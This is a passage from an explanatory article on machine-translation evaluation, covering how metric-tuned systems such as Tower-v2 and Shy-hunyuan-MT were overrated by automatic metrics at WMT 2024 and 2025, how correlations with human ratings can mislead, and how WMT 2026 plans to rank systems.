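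They tested the correction on the 2024 WMT competition, in which a Tower-v2 system had used MBR decoding with COMET. Automatic metrics ranked it first in all 11 language pairs, but human judges did not. The test looked at how well each metric compared this system with its rivals. For each pair of systems, let $p_h$ be the p-value for one system being better according to people, and $p_m$ the p-value according to the metric. The metric's accuracy is the average of

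$$1 - |p_h - p_m|.$$

| Metric | All rivals | Three leading chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| COMET, corrected | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The correction barely changed accuracy across all rivals and improved it by only 0.007 for the chatbots, where the comparison covers just 32 pairs of systems. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from every other system reached an accuracy of 0.8656 across all rivals. But it was the best of 18 versions that Pombal and colleagues compared on the same human ratings, so its advantage may be partly luck.

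Surprisingly, uncorrected COMET was at least as accurate as the single metrics that might have replaced it. chrF, the metric least like COMET, was by far the worst. On the chatbots, it did worse than a metric that always returned a $p_m$ of 0.5, which would score at least 0.5. A held-out metric therefore has to be accurate as well as independent, and in translation the accurate metrics tend to be closely related. Image researchers face a similar problem when they use CLIP to check a generator trained on SigLIP2.

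Another approach is to have the system choose its translations using several metrics together. Pombal and colleagues report that Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag found in 2024 that metrics are biased towards translations chosen with the same metric or a related one, and that choosing with several metrics agreed better with human judgments. Combining metrics reduces the influence of any one metric's faults, but each metric used this way is no longer available for an independent check.

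### Why an earlier correlation may not hold

People usually trust a metric because it correlated well with human ratings in the past, but that correlation depends on which systems were compared. Suppose five systems have a true quality of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a metric scores them correctly, so the correlation is 1. One team then tunes the system with a quality of 2 until it scores 5, without making it better. The correlation drops to 0.66.

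Adding a terrible system whose quality and score are both −10 raises the correlation to 0.98. The tuned system still ties for first place on the metric, so one outlier is enough to hide the mistake. An outlier can also lower the correlation, as the human-assisted translation did in the 2005 evaluation of BLEU.

Something similar happens with real systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) lists automatic scores for 37 systems that translated from English to Egyptian Arabic. Across all 37, CometKiwi scores and ratings by the language model GPT-4.1 have a correlation of 0.76, but among the 13 systems with the best MetricX scores, the correlation is −0.71. Both metrics give the bad systems low scores, but they tend to rank the good ones differently.

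Eight of those 13 systems came from competitors, and four were general-purpose language models that the organisers added. The competitors' systems averaged 0.64 on CometKiwi, compared with 0.56 for the general models, but 71 on GPT-4.1's ratings, compared with 79. At least five of the eight used MBR decoding or quality estimation to choose their output, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). Their CometKiwi scores may therefore be too high. But GPT-4.1 is one of the general models, and its ratings of them may also be too high, so the scores alone can't show which group translates better.

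### How WMT ranks optimised systems

The organisers of WMT 2025 knew that some competitors had optimised for the metrics. Their preliminary ranking averaged five scores from three kinds of metric: ratings by two language models, two learned metrics that use a reference, and CometKiwi, which does not. For each score $x$, they calculated

$$z = \frac{x - \text{median}}{\text{best} - \text{25th percentile}},$$

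and then took the average of the five results. This scaling prevents a few very bad systems from stretching the scale and making all the good ones look alike.

Averaging the metrics doesn't remove the bias. Kocmi and colleagues warned that their ranking might favour systems that use MBR decoding or quality estimation to choose among candidates. They included the language-model ratings partly to counter this, but some teams had used the same rating method as a training reward. They also noted that learned metrics tend to agree with one another, so combining them gives less protection than combining independent metrics would.

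The human evaluation confirmed the concern. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human judges placed it considerably lower than the top systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, beat the other systems in 14 language pairs. For English to Czech, the automatic ranking had put Shy-hunyuan-MT ahead of Gemini because the three learned metrics scored it higher, although both language models used as judges rated Gemini slightly higher.

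Shy-hunyuan-MT, with only 7 billion parameters, was still the best entry in the category for open models with at most 20 billion, where it was among the winners for 10 language pairs. According to the published list of entries, its developers used preference tuning, which trains a system on pairs of better and worse outputs. The list does not mention MBR decoding. The gap between the system's automatic and human rankings shows that the metrics overrated it, but not how much of that came from tuning to them.

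The automatic ranking mattered even though people had the final say, because it determined which systems they judged. For each language pair, the organisers picked the eight highest-ranked systems in the open category and then filled the remaining places, usually up to 18, with the highest-ranked of the rest. A system that wasn't picked kept its automatic rank as its official result. A team that tuned its system to the metrics could therefore keep a better system out of the human evaluation.

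WMT (2026) plans to have people judge every system submitted this year except obviously broken ones, though if there are too many it may also drop some of the weakest entries outside the open category. It won't publish a preliminary automatic ranking. Competitors can still use metrics to train their systems and choose translations, but most will no longer need a high automatic score to reach the human judges.
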